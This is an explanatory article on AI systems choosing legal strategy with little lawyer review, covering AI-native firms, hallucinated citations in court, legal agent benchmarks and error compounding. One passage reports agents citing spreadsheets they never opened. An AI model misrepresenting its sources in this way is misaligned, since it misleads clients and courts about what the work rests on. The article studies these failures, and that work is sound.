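# Automated legal strategy without human oversight: how errors and injustices arise and how they are caught

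## What automated legal strategy is, and where no lawyer reviews it

In automated legal strategy, an AI system chooses claims, arguments, procedural steps, contract terms or negotiating positions for a party. Lawyers traditionally make these choices, or advise the client who makes them. Software now makes some of them too. Most of that software contains a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of the software's output reaches a court, or the other side of a deal, before any lawyer has reviewed it.

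Most legal strategy consists of small, practical decisions. A plumber in England whose customer has not paid a £2,000 invoice, for example, must first decide whether to sue. In small claims, which cover sums up to about £10,000, the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal costs, so a solicitor can cost more than the debt. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, made this point in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast episode of August 2025. The plumber then has to decide whether to sue the man who telephoned him or the limited company that man runs. He would usually claim under the contract, but if the two never agreed a price, he may have to ask for a reasonable sum instead. His evidence is the invoice, some text messages and perhaps a workmate who heard the customer agree to the extra work. If the customer offers £1,400 to settle, the plumber has to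 weigh that against the chance of losing and the months of waiting. There is also a deadline for suing, which lawyers call limitation. It is six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for a deed, a more formal kind of contract, as Young explained in Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*.

The same choices come up outside court. Suppose the plumber negotiates a maintenance contract with a landlord. He has to decide whether to sign, which of the landlord's companies to bind, and whether to ask its owner for a guarantee. He picks terms to press for, such as a deposit and payment within fourteen days, and others to give up, much as he would pick a legal ground in a lawsuit. His evidence is what other landlords accept, and at some point he has to stop bargaining and take the offer.

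### How an agent arrives at a strategy

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as search, file access and drafting. Given the plumber's problem, it starts with intake, in which it reads the invoice, the messages and his answers to questions, and extracts names, dates and sums. The next step is retrieval, in which the program searches a collection such as statutes, judgments or the client's own papers for passages to add to the model's input. Some passages will come from precedent, past court decisions that later courts must or may follow on the same point of law.

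The agent uses the facts and the passages to list the issues, such as whether the deadline to sue for the debt has passed, whether the two sides agreed a price, and whether the customer might say that the boiler still leaks. It then chooses a position, for instance to sue the company in contract, claim interest and leave out the disputed extra work. After that, it writes the draft. The last step is to send the draft to the other side or file it, which means delivering it to a court so that it becomes part of the case. A reviewer who sees only the finished draft can see the position the agent chose, but not the other defendants and grounds it left out.

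This process carries two legal risks from the start. The first is hallucinated authority, which is a case, quotation or statute that an AI system invented, or a real one cited for a holding it does not contain. The second is the loss of privilege, the client's right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer about a legal matter from the opponent. Privilege can be lost at intake, before the agent writes anything. Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI* reports that the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales warned in August 2026 that putting confidential client information into public AI tools will likely breach confidentiality and may permanently waive privilege. An immigration tribunal had made a similar observation earlier that year, in a side remark that does not bind other courts.

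A negotiation follows much the same steps. In the American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, John Nay, the founder of the New York firm Norm Law, gives an example in which deal documents arrive at midnight. An AI agent compares them with the standard form for that kind of deal, the client's playbook (its list of preferred and acceptable terms) and the term sheet, then picks out the points on which the client would want to push. It finishes by 12:35 a.m., before any human has looked at anything.

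### Who looks before it goes out

What happens after 12:35 a.m. differs from one provider to the next. Five arrangements cover most of the ground:

- A lawyer decides the strategy and uses the software only for searching or drafting.
- A lawyer approves a draft in which the software has already chosen the position.
- A lawyer signs the draft without reading it.
- The client alone approves it.
- Nobody approves it, and the software files or sends it unprompted.

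A lawyer who asks an AI assistant for cases, reads them and then picks the argument is still deciding. Nay calls this the copilot approach and contrasts it with that of his own firm, Norm Law, where an agent makes the first pass and a licensed attorney must approve everything that leaves the firm. Norm Law is an AI-native law firm, built around AI from the beginning instead of adding it to an existing practice. Goodman surveyed several of these firms for the *Law Gazette* early in 2026 and found that all of them used human lawyers to review and approve what the agents produced.

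It is unclear how closely those lawyers read. *The AI-native law firm* (Vajpei and Mishra, 2025) lists Crosby, which reviews contracts with a median turnaround of 58 minutes, and Covenant, where six lawyers offer reviews of investment partnership agreements at $900 a document. Such figures come largely from the companies and their investors, and they do not show how long a lawyer spends reading. That time determines whether the lawyer has reviewed the document or merely signed it, which the signature alone does not show.

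Unchecked AI output has reached courts through large conventional firms. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that the London firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in 2026 by relying on AI search results, then referred itself to its regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026) traces the error to a junior lawyer's research, which had produced an insolvency rule that did not exist. The American firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York judge over invented citations in a filing. In both cases, senior lawyers may have read the text carefully, but no check against the original sources stopped the errors before they reached the judge. The SRA received 42 reports of suspected AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

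When self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, file a claim or defence taken from a general chatbot, they are the only people who review it first. Young told the American Arbitration Association's podcast that judges, ministers and the regulator in England were all worried about people turning to such products, because the answers can be inaccurate or misleading and a party who misleads a court can be in serious trouble. A plumber who asks a chatbot for help with a claim over an invoice, for example, can check the invoice date, but he asked because he doesn't know the law well, so he is poorly placed to tell whether the chatbot has it right.

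Software could technically file a claim without anyone's approval, since at least one English court service already accepts claim forms as data from a law firm's software. None of the firms described here claims to work that way. Two come closer than the rest, and press coverage has at times described both as if no human were involved.

### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services through AI. The firm pursues business debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. Young founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist who became a software developer.

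Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the early stages of a claim. The user uploads the invoice and any contract to Garfield, which checks whether the claim is within the limitation period and uses Companies House, the public register of companies, to check whether the debtor is solvent. The user then chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor doesn't pay, Garfield drafts the claim form and the statement of the claim, and files them electronically with the County Court after the user approves them.

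The next step depends on how the debtor responds. If the debtor does not respond, Garfield prepares an application for default judgment. A court gives this kind of judgment, without deciding the merits, against a party who did not respond or whose response it struck out. An admission usually leads to a discussion about time to pay. A defence leads to compulsory telephone mediation and, if that fails, a short hearing. Garfield assembles the documents and a written outline of the argument for the hearing.

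Two kinds of software do this work. An expert system, a set of rules that programmers write from a specialist's knowledge (here Young's), has overall control and always gives the same output for the same input. Long said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast that ordinary program code, rather than a language model, checks whether the claim is under the £10,000 limit and within the limitation period. Several language models run in parallel under the expert system's control. They extract details from the documents, such as a company number on an invoice, and revise parts of the claim on the user's instructions. The SRA added in its 2025 news release *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* that the system cannot propose case law, which removes an obvious way for invented cases to enter a claim.

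This design lets errors pass from one kind of software to the other. If a model misreads the date on the invoice, the limitation rule will run correctly on the wrong date. To catch such errors, Garfield shows users what it has extracted, asks them to correct it, and takes no step until they approve.

Software that tells a business whether it has a claim, frames that claim and drafts the answer to a counterclaim is doing legal strategy, because it chooses positions for a party. This is true even if the provider says the software does not give legal advice. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* noted that Garfield's website disclaims advice on the merits of a case. When the Law Gazette tried Garfield's chat function in 2026, it replied that it was an AI legal assistant and could not give legal advice.

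Young's accounts of how Garfield operates describe human checks beyond the user's own. They contradict Robbie (2026), *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, which reported that the firm had won at trial "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". At the launch, Young was watching every document from live claims and planned to move later to samples chosen by risk. Early in 2026 he told Goodman that he checked all documents before submission, partly because the regulatory rules required it. Thomas (2026), *Future of law*, reports that in April he described two layers: users review and approve every document, and a lawyer checks those that a language model helped to create before they go out. The lawyer's check in this account covers less than "all documents", which may reflect a change of practice or only a looser description of the same one.

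Young does intend to automate some of the checking. Garfield's auto-check program already examines letters sent before the court stage, and he expects it eventually to take over checking these letters and pass only doubtful cases to a human. By his own figure, it is 99% accurate. He told Thomas that lawyers now rarely need to change the output, and that the human in the loop might soon be more of a risk than a benefit.

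The trial took place at Wandsworth County Court, where Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, sought £7,000 in fees from a client who would not pay. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, published in June 2026, she used Garfield for everything from the first letter to the trial bundle, including four witness statements and the response to a counterclaim. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case for three hours. The judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim but did not comment on Garfield's part in the case, and the Law Gazette reported that the court had not published the judgment. The win is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the drafting. In his remarks on the case, Young did not mention any change to the checks he had described in April.

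"AI-only" is also misleading because, as Legal IT Insider's *Comment* pointed out, the SRA authorised a firm with responsible humans in it and did not certify a piece of software. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Young as head of legal practice.

### LawFairy

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, works on immigration and nationality. The "AI" in "AI-only" is doubtful here as well. Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer who taught himself to program, wrote the immigration rules out as decision pathways, so the same facts always give the same result. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, he prefers not to call this AI because people now take the word to mean language models. The rules alone produce the legal conclusion, and LawFairy uses generative AI, the kind that writes text, only for what the firm, quoted in the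 Law Gazette, calls a "clear interface".

Panasar said that he and others, including immigration lawyers, had already tested the system thousands of times, and that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision. A customer who pays £149 for an eligibility report can thus receive and act on it without any lawyer having read it. Of the firms described here, this is the clearest case of legal work being used on the client's judgment alone, though the report goes to the client rather than to a court or an opponent.

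The arrangement depends on the software recognising which cases the rules do not settle. Sebastian Jenks, the firm's head of commercial, told Thomas that a large proportion of immigration cases depend on objective criteria. The rest require someone to evaluate whether an applicant is credible, whether a refusal would interfere too far with family life, or whether someone needs protection as a refugee. For these, the system organises the evidence and flags the case for a human. Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, warned that the software may fail to recognise when facts fall under an exception or a discretion that the coded rules do not capture. It would then not flag the case.

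LawFairy (2026) announced its launch on 2 April with more than 55 immigration and nationality routes. Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that it covered more than 70 by November. Generative AI still had no part in the legal conclusions. Customers who want a lawyer now choose one from a panel of 12 firms and a few independent solicitors, and pay separately.

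Rose's article also describes the first consumer to complete a case, a Swiss man whose adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category. LawFairy's assessment identified the right category, and the firm referred him that day to a solicitor, Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe. She found further unresolved issues before taking the corrected application to approval in September. Rose does not say whether the software should have caught those issues, but a customer who bought only the £149 report would have had to find them himself.

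## Wrong law, missing facts and incomplete work

Omissions in legal work are harder to find than invented cases. Anyone can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, but finding a defence that the draft doesn't mention takes about as long as the original work did. Courts have so far caught mostly invented cases. Tests of AI agents find far more omissions, because the lawyers who write the tests decide beforehand what a complete answer must contain.

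### From invented cases to issues nobody raised

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question that helps to tell these errors apart. A Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight chose two trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought them and leased them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. Four months after delivery, the refrigeration failed in both. The manufacturer promised repairs under its warranty but then went bankrupt, and the haulier stopped paying rent. The question is whether the haulier can legally do that.

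Virginia law treats this agreement as a finance lease, in which the lessor supplies the money and has no part in choosing the goods. A business that has accepted goods under such a lease has to pay the rent even if the goods don't work.

An invented case is the easiest error to find, because a search for its name would find nothing. For example, an agent might cite a nonexistent Virginia decision that lets a business stop paying for a broken trailer. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It includes *Sinkova*, a Canadian immigration case of May 2026 in which the Federal Court struck out a self-represented litigant's written argument that cited six invented cases.

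A false quotation takes slightly more work to catch than an invented case. The cited case exists, so a search finds it, and the reviewer has to open the judgment to see that the quoted words aren't in it. For *Miller v. Regions Bank*, an Alabama case from the same month, Charlotin lists four false quotations by a lawyer and no invented case.

If the agent misdescribes a real case, the reviewer has to read and understand the judgment to notice. Suppose the agent cites a real decision about an ordinary equipment lease as if it also covered finance leases. The name, reference and quotation are correct, and the reviewer can tell only from the court's reasoning that the decision doesn't help the haulier. In *Butler v. Fidelity*, a New York federal case, the only error Charlotin records is one misdescribed case.

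An agent can describe a decision accurately and still rely on outdated law, because a higher court has since overruled the decision or the legislature has changed the statute it interpreted. Even a careful reading of the decision won't reveal this, so the reviewer has to look up later rulings and amendments.

The remaining errors are omissions. The agent could correctly write that a business can often withhold rent for defective equipment, and cite good authority for it, but miss the exception for finance leases. It could advise the haulier to claim against the bankrupt manufacturer without mentioning that creditors usually have a deadline for such claims. It could leave out the total rent on both trailers over the full term, $264,000, which the haulier needs to know to decide sensibly what to offer in a settlement. Or it could answer the question about rent correctly but never mention the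 claim in the bankruptcy.

A reviewer can check each citation, quotation and number in a draft against its source, and the length of the draft limits how long this takes. This check doesn't reveal omissions, because every sentence in an incomplete draft may be true. To find omissions, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the draft should contain. A checklist can cover the points that come up in every case, such as the deadline for suing, but for anything specific to the client, someone has to read the papers and research the law again.

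The other side won't help either, because although it has every reason to tell the judge about an invented case, it benefits from keeping quiet about a good defence that the haulier has overlooked.

### What courts have caught

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It held 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 1,522 at the end of May 2026, according to Charlotin's own page. Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor, reported that the page listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

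These figures count only detected errors. A case enters the database only if AI output reached a court or tribunal, somebody noticed a problem, and the judge discussed it more than in passing. Charlotin excludes mere allegations of hallucination, though he includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI remained unconfirmed. He also doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI output over the same period, so the total of 2,184 can't be converted into an error rate. The growth could reflect more use of AI, more checking by judges and opponents, or both. Contracts, demand letters and claims that settled early rarely come before a judge, so most of their errors aren't counted.

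Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated. Five more involved false quotations but no fabrication, only *Butler* rested on misdescription alone, and two had no label. AI systems may invent cases more often than they misread them, but the same pattern would appear if courts mainly found errors that a quick search can reveal. Because the database covers only hallucinations, it also leaves out issues that a party never raised.

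Fabricated authority can go undetected until appeal. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal of May 2026, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as apparent users of AI, and the appeal court reversed the judgment.

Measuring the software's error rate requires a fixed set of questions with known answers. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools this way in *Hallucination-Free?*, first circulated in 2024. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, according to a summary by Drozdov and colleagues. Those products are now too old to provide much evidence about current agents, and a hallucination rate doesn't measure how often answers were incomplete.

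### Legal Research Bench

Legal Research Bench measures completeness directly. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, built it with 15 practising American lawyers, who spent about four hours on each of its 413 questions. For each question, they wrote a reference answer and listed the criteria they judged a correct answer had to meet. There are nine criteria per question on average, and twelve for the trailer question.

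Drozdov and colleagues gave the questions to thirteen models released between February and June 2026. Each worked as an agent that could search the web and a database of court opinions, open the results, and search again within the documents it had stored. Each agent had three hours per question but rarely took as long as one hour.

The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of questions on which the answer met every criterion and every link in it led to the cited authority. The second score gives partial credit and more weight to the more important criteria. A language model marked the answers, after a test in which its marks matched those of a panel of lawyers at least as often as the lawyers' marks matched one another's.

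Five of the thirteen models show how far apart the two scores are:

| Model | All-pass rate | Partial credit | All-pass rate without tools | Turns per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 11.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 58.5 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 25.2 | $2.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 99.6 | $1.74 |
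| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 46.6 | $1.90 |

The best model earned 85% of the credit but omitted or got wrong something essential on more than half of the questions. Across all models, about 41% of the answers with such failures missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Most of the others missed a particular statute, rule or controlling case.

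About 73% of all answers failed, but only 4.3% of all answers met every criterion and failed only because a citation link was invalid or led to the wrong place. Software that checked only the links would have passed most of the failed answers, assuming their links worked.

Results also varied by area of law. Averaged over the models, the all-pass rate was 44.2% in health law, 32.2% in administrative law and 14.9% in family law, where the best model reached only 24.4%. Questions that required the agent to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree or two sets of rules that overlap, had an all-pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Every model did worse on them, and longer lists of criteria don't explain the gap. This is a problem for automated strategy because a party often has to choose a position where the authorities conflict. Outdated law caused less trouble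 than one might expect, as questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid had an all-pass rate of 28.7%, close to the average.

When the models had no tools and had to answer in one go from what they had learned in training, the all-pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the best model scored 8.7%. Even the weakest model with tools scored higher than the strongest without them. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the reliability of a chatbot that answers a legal question without looking anything up.

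Once the models had tools, however, those that used them more were not reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the fewest turns of any model. Kimi K2.6 took almost a hundred turns per question and made 112 tool calls, and 15.5% of its answers passed. GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Opus and scored slightly lower.

On the trailer question, Opus made 38 tool calls and cited eight genuine authorities, but missed one of the twelve criteria. Kimi made 174 calls and met all twelve, but failed because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the database of court opinions and earned 76% of the credit from web searches. A reviewer would probably have noticed Kimi's missing citations at once. Opus's answer would have been the most dangerous of the three to skim, because every authority it cited was genuine.

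Reviewers are tempted to skim long answers. The lawyers' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Drozdov and colleagues found that much of the extra text in the published examples was headings, background and undisputed legal tests. A reviewer has to read all of this text, but it doesn't show what is missing.

Newer models do better, but even the best agent on Vals AI's running leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), still gives an incomplete or wrong answer to more than four questions in ten. As of 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75%. Three models tied for second place with 55.29%, one question behind the leader if the board uses the 208-question test set, as the published counts suggest. Price is again a poor guide to accuracy, since two of those three models, Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude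 Fable 5.1, cost $0.59 and $23.06 per question respectively. Family law remained the hardest area, with a best score of 45.5%, or ten questions out of 22.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Legal Research Bench requires the agent to find the law, while the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal software company Harvey released in May 2026, gives it a client's documents to turn into finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. The public version has 1,251 matters in 24 areas of practice. A typical matter comes with seven documents and 57 criteria, and the agent must meet every criterion to complete it. *Harvey LAB*, a page by Mercor, a company that runs the test, describes a task whose 57 criteria cover nine legal issues spread across the documents.

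Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported for Harvey that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of the tasks in a separate private set. Agents that checked a draft and then changed it had an all-pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while the rate for those that never went back to their draft was 1.2 points lower. This is only a correlation, and better models may simply revise more. Still, 1.5 points is a large difference when the best model completes 7.1% of tasks.

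*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026), a much larger study published in June, tested ten combinations of model and agent software on the whole public set, for 12,510 runs in all. Four combinations included the study's own framework, Parthenon, which among other things makes the agent check its work before release. The other six were baselines. The strongest baseline was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for agents that work on files. It met 82.8% of the criteria and completed 148 matters, about one in eight. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, met almost as many criteria (79.8%) but completed only 47 matters. Each matter has dozens of criteria, so missing a few more on average is enough to greatly reduce the number completed.

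Geng and Liu then sorted the 15,171 criteria that GPT-5.5 had failed. Five classes make up nearly two thirds of them:

| Class of error | Failed criteria | Share of failures | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 3,497 | 23.1% | A party, an exhibit or a fact about the transaction |
| Numbers and dates | 2,508 | 16.5% | An amount, threshold, formula, date or deadline |
| Use of legal rules | 1,464 | 9.6% | A required rule, clause, standard or condition |
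| Form of the work | 1,283 | 8.5% | The right type of document, a section, or a usable table or markup |
| Coverage | 935 | 6.2% | Any treatment of a source, issue or clause that the task called for |

Most of these are omissions. Only 4% of the failures are missing links to a source, the defect closest to a bad citation.

The exact shares should be treated with some caution because a program sorted the failures, not a lawyer. It looked for keywords in each criterion and in the grader's explanation, and assigned the first class that matched. Since it checked for numbers and dates first, an explanation that mentioned both a missing party and a date would count as an error of numbers and dates. Almost a quarter of the failures matched nothing and went into "other". Geng and Liu found much the same mix of errors in all 24 areas of practice, which suggests that the agents have general weaknesses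 in handling documents, but the similarity may also be partly due to using the same keywords in every area.

Their examples from individual runs are easier to interpret. In one, the agent had to extract the financial conditions from a set of loan documents. It opened all seven and searched them for the relevant terms, but its memo left out the formula for calculating the borrower's earnings and two caps, of 15% and $7.5 million. In another, the agent opened all eleven documents but summarised the wrong arbitration award, with the wrong parties and arbitrators. In a third, a memo on merger filing strategy omitted both the market-concentration thresholds and the damaging phrases in the client's own papers, which a competition regulator would presumably look for.

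The agents in these runs had opened every file, so a log showing that an agent read everything is poor evidence that its draft includes the facts. In other runs, agents cited spreadsheets they had never opened.

Comparing different models can't show whether a model does better when it puts in more effort, so Geng and Liu also tested models at different effort settings. On ten hard matters, higher settings helped on average, but not reliably. GPT-5.5 improved at the "high" setting and got worse again at the one above it. On a few matters, accuracy at the top setting was less than half of what it had been at medium, because the additional reasoning committed the model to a wrong approach. Ten matters is a small sample, but the results suggest that more computing time doesn't guarantee more complete work.

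Three organisations have since run Harvey's benchmark on newer models:

- Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gave 14.2% for the best model in July, and 13 of the 28 models completed nothing.
- Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard puts Claude Opus 5 first with 17.8%.
- Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) had Gemini 4 Argon in the lead on 19 November with 27.08%.

These scores don't form a clean trend because the software, graders and task versions differ. The tasks also contained mistakes. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Under all-pass grading, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass, so up to 17 of the 120 private tasks may have been impossible, and some earlier scores were probably too low. The improvement since May is still too large for these mistakes to explain all of it.

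Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in the November run. At that rate, it would miss about two criteria on a task with 57. Whether those two matter depends on the case, and a client can't tell from the finished memo which criteria were missed.

*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the current version from Artificial Analysis, adds a check for hallucinations against the client's documents. A task gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The leaderboard at the start of December 2026 shows that inventing things and leaving things out are largely separate problems. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model listed, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra on its medium setting averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, but scored 8.1% because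 it missed more of the criteria. The leader, Astra for Law 6.2, hallucinated just as rarely and scored 20.8%.

### Lawyers' own errors, and questions without a right answer

None of these figures shows that lawyers would do better. Drozdov and colleagues report no lawyers' scores on their questions, and Geng and Liu assume 100% human accuracy as the standard that finished work should meet. A supervised associate who had to satisfy 57 criteria would surely miss some too. An earlier Vals study did include lawyers, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT all beat lawyers who did the research by hand. But that study used ordinary research questions, so its result doesn't apply to all-pass grading of long tasks.

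A bigger gap for automated strategy is that all-pass grading works only when experts can agree on the answers. Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with such answers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out strategy, judgment under uncertainty, advice to clients, negotiation, and drafting decisions with several acceptable answers. Harvey's tasks include memos on strategy, but the graders check them against a fixed list of points. A memo could contain every point and still recommend a bad plan, or it could recommend a good plan that the lawyers who wrote the list hadn't thought of.

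The test question ends with the haulier owing the rent, but the haulier must still decide what to do. It could pay the arrears and repair the trailers itself, or offer the finance company a lump sum to take them back. It could also keep withholding payment and bet that the finance company would rather renegotiate than sue over two broken trailers. The right choice depends on how much cash it has, what a replacement costs and how the finance company usually treats customers in default. An agent that has missed the rule on finance leases will probably choose badly, so the research scores matter. But a score of 43% or 56% doesn't measure how often an agent that knows the rule would choose well.

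The tests also don't reward an agent for recognising that a task is beyond its ability. Drozdov and colleagues leave to future work the measurement of whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for missing information or refer a question to a human. If no lawyer reads the draft, the client would need the agent to do these things.

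## How one error spreads through the steps of a case

Each step of a case uses the results of earlier steps, so one mistake at intake can distort the claim, the evidence and the settlement even if every later step is done correctly. A good example is the date of accrual, which is the first day the claimant could have sued. The limitation period runs from this date. For an unpaid debt, it is usually the day payment fell due.

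Suppose the plumber's £2,000 consists of £1,600 for a boiler he fitted in October 2020 and £400 for a repair in 2022. The customer was short of money in 2020, so the two agreed in writing that the £1,600 would fall due on 31 March 2021. The plumber has six years from then, until the end of March 2027, to sue for it. In December 2026 an agent reads his papers, counts the six years from the day he finished the boiler, and concludes that they ran out in October. That would probably have been right without the written agreement.

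The agent wrongly notes that the boiler claim is out of time, but every later step is competent. It picks the repair as the only claim worth bringing and drafts a claim form for £400 plus interest. It asks the plumber for photographs of the repair but not for the text messages about the boiler. It then puts his chance of winning at 80%, which makes the case worth about £320, and advises him to accept £350 to settle everything the customer owes. With the right date, the case would have been worth £1,600 at the same 80% chance.

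The written agreement is still among the papers, but the later steps rely on the agent's note, which contains only the conclusion. If the plumber rejects the offer and waits, the boiler claim will expire at the end of March, making the agent's mistaken conclusion true.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail, calls this pattern history error accumulation. Later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, and the result can be consistent but wrong. In a small example from *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), an agent invented an answer at step seven and used it at step eight to search for nearby charging stations.

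### Multiplying the steps

If a case comes out right only when every step is right, and the steps are independent, the chance of a correct outcome is the product of the chances that each step is right. For thirty steps at 98% each, that is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If a check after each step catches and corrects four in five errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a correct outcome rises to 0.996³⁰, or about 89%.

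*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to one half. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the answer is ln 0.5 divided by ln p. That is about 34 steps when p is 98% and about 69 when p is 99%. A client would hardly notice this gain of one percentage point in a single letter, but it doubles the length of case that the agent can handle.

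The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that each step has the same, independent chance of being right and that the agent never corrects itself.

The results of Legal Research Bench allow a rough test of independence. The best model in the original study earned 85.4% of the available credit, and questions had 9.4 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, the model would have met all of them on about 0.854 to the power of 9.4, or 23%, of the questions. It met all of them on 42.9%, a figure that excludes answers that failed only because of a bad link.

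The comparison is rough because the credit is weighted, so 85.4% is not exactly the share of criteria met. Questions also differ in how many criteria they have, and those with few raise the all-pass rate. But the gap remains among questions with many criteria. Doing the same multiplication for each of the thirteen models and averaging the results gives a predicted all-pass rate of about 6% for a question with thirteen criteria. Drozdov and colleagues found 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more.

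Errors therefore cluster, so a reviewer who finds one should expect more. One reason is that some questions are harder than others, and the models tended to fail on the same ones. Another is probably that one error leads to others, as in the boiler example, since an agent that misses the rule on finance leases will fail every criterion that depends on it. The scores don't show how much each cause contributes. Either way, the formula underestimates both how often a whole piece of work is right and how much is wrong with the work that fails. The best model's failed answers lost about a quarter of their credit on average, compared with just under a fifth if errors were independent.

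A different kind of experiment also found clustering. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for an edit and then its reverse, which should restore the original. One task was to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After ten such pairs of edits, three of the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

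About 80% of this damage came from a few bad rounds, in each of which a document lost at least a tenth of its score. Claude Opus 4.6 had such a failure in the first pair of edits in 13.7% of its runs. If every pair had carried the same independent risk, 77% of the runs would have had at least one failure by the end, but only 49.7% did. When a contract goes through ten rounds of changes, a careful check of the first few versions is therefore weak evidence about the last. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, and a reader is more likely to notice a missing paragraph than a changed sum.

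Laban and his co-authors work for Microsoft, which later published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. The simple tools the researchers tried made the results slightly worse.

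### How often agents repair their own mistakes

The other assumption, that agents never correct themselves, is too strong. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381 errors, including 50 critical errors that caused the failures. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331. Another 31.4% lasted until the end. The rest, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used, were never corrected but affected nothing.

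The effect of an unrepaired error on later steps is less clear. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, and the effect was no weaker in larger models. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

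That is encouraging for current agents, many of which use such models. But the experiment scored each addition separately, whether or not the starting total was correct. If a model correctly adds the next number to a wrong total, the step is scored as correct even though the new total is also wrong. The agent in the boiler example likewise calculates the settlement value correctly from a claim that is £1,600 too small.

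*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, as the written agreement does in the plumber's papers. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

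The last result looks worse than it is because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and traced only the error that led to each failure, which leaves out most of the cases where a repair worked. The finding about unused evidence is more informative because it means the material for a correction was usually available. A language model annotated the runs one at a time and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of the records. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had previously labelled, it placed the origin of the error earlier than they had placed the decisive mistake, though the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

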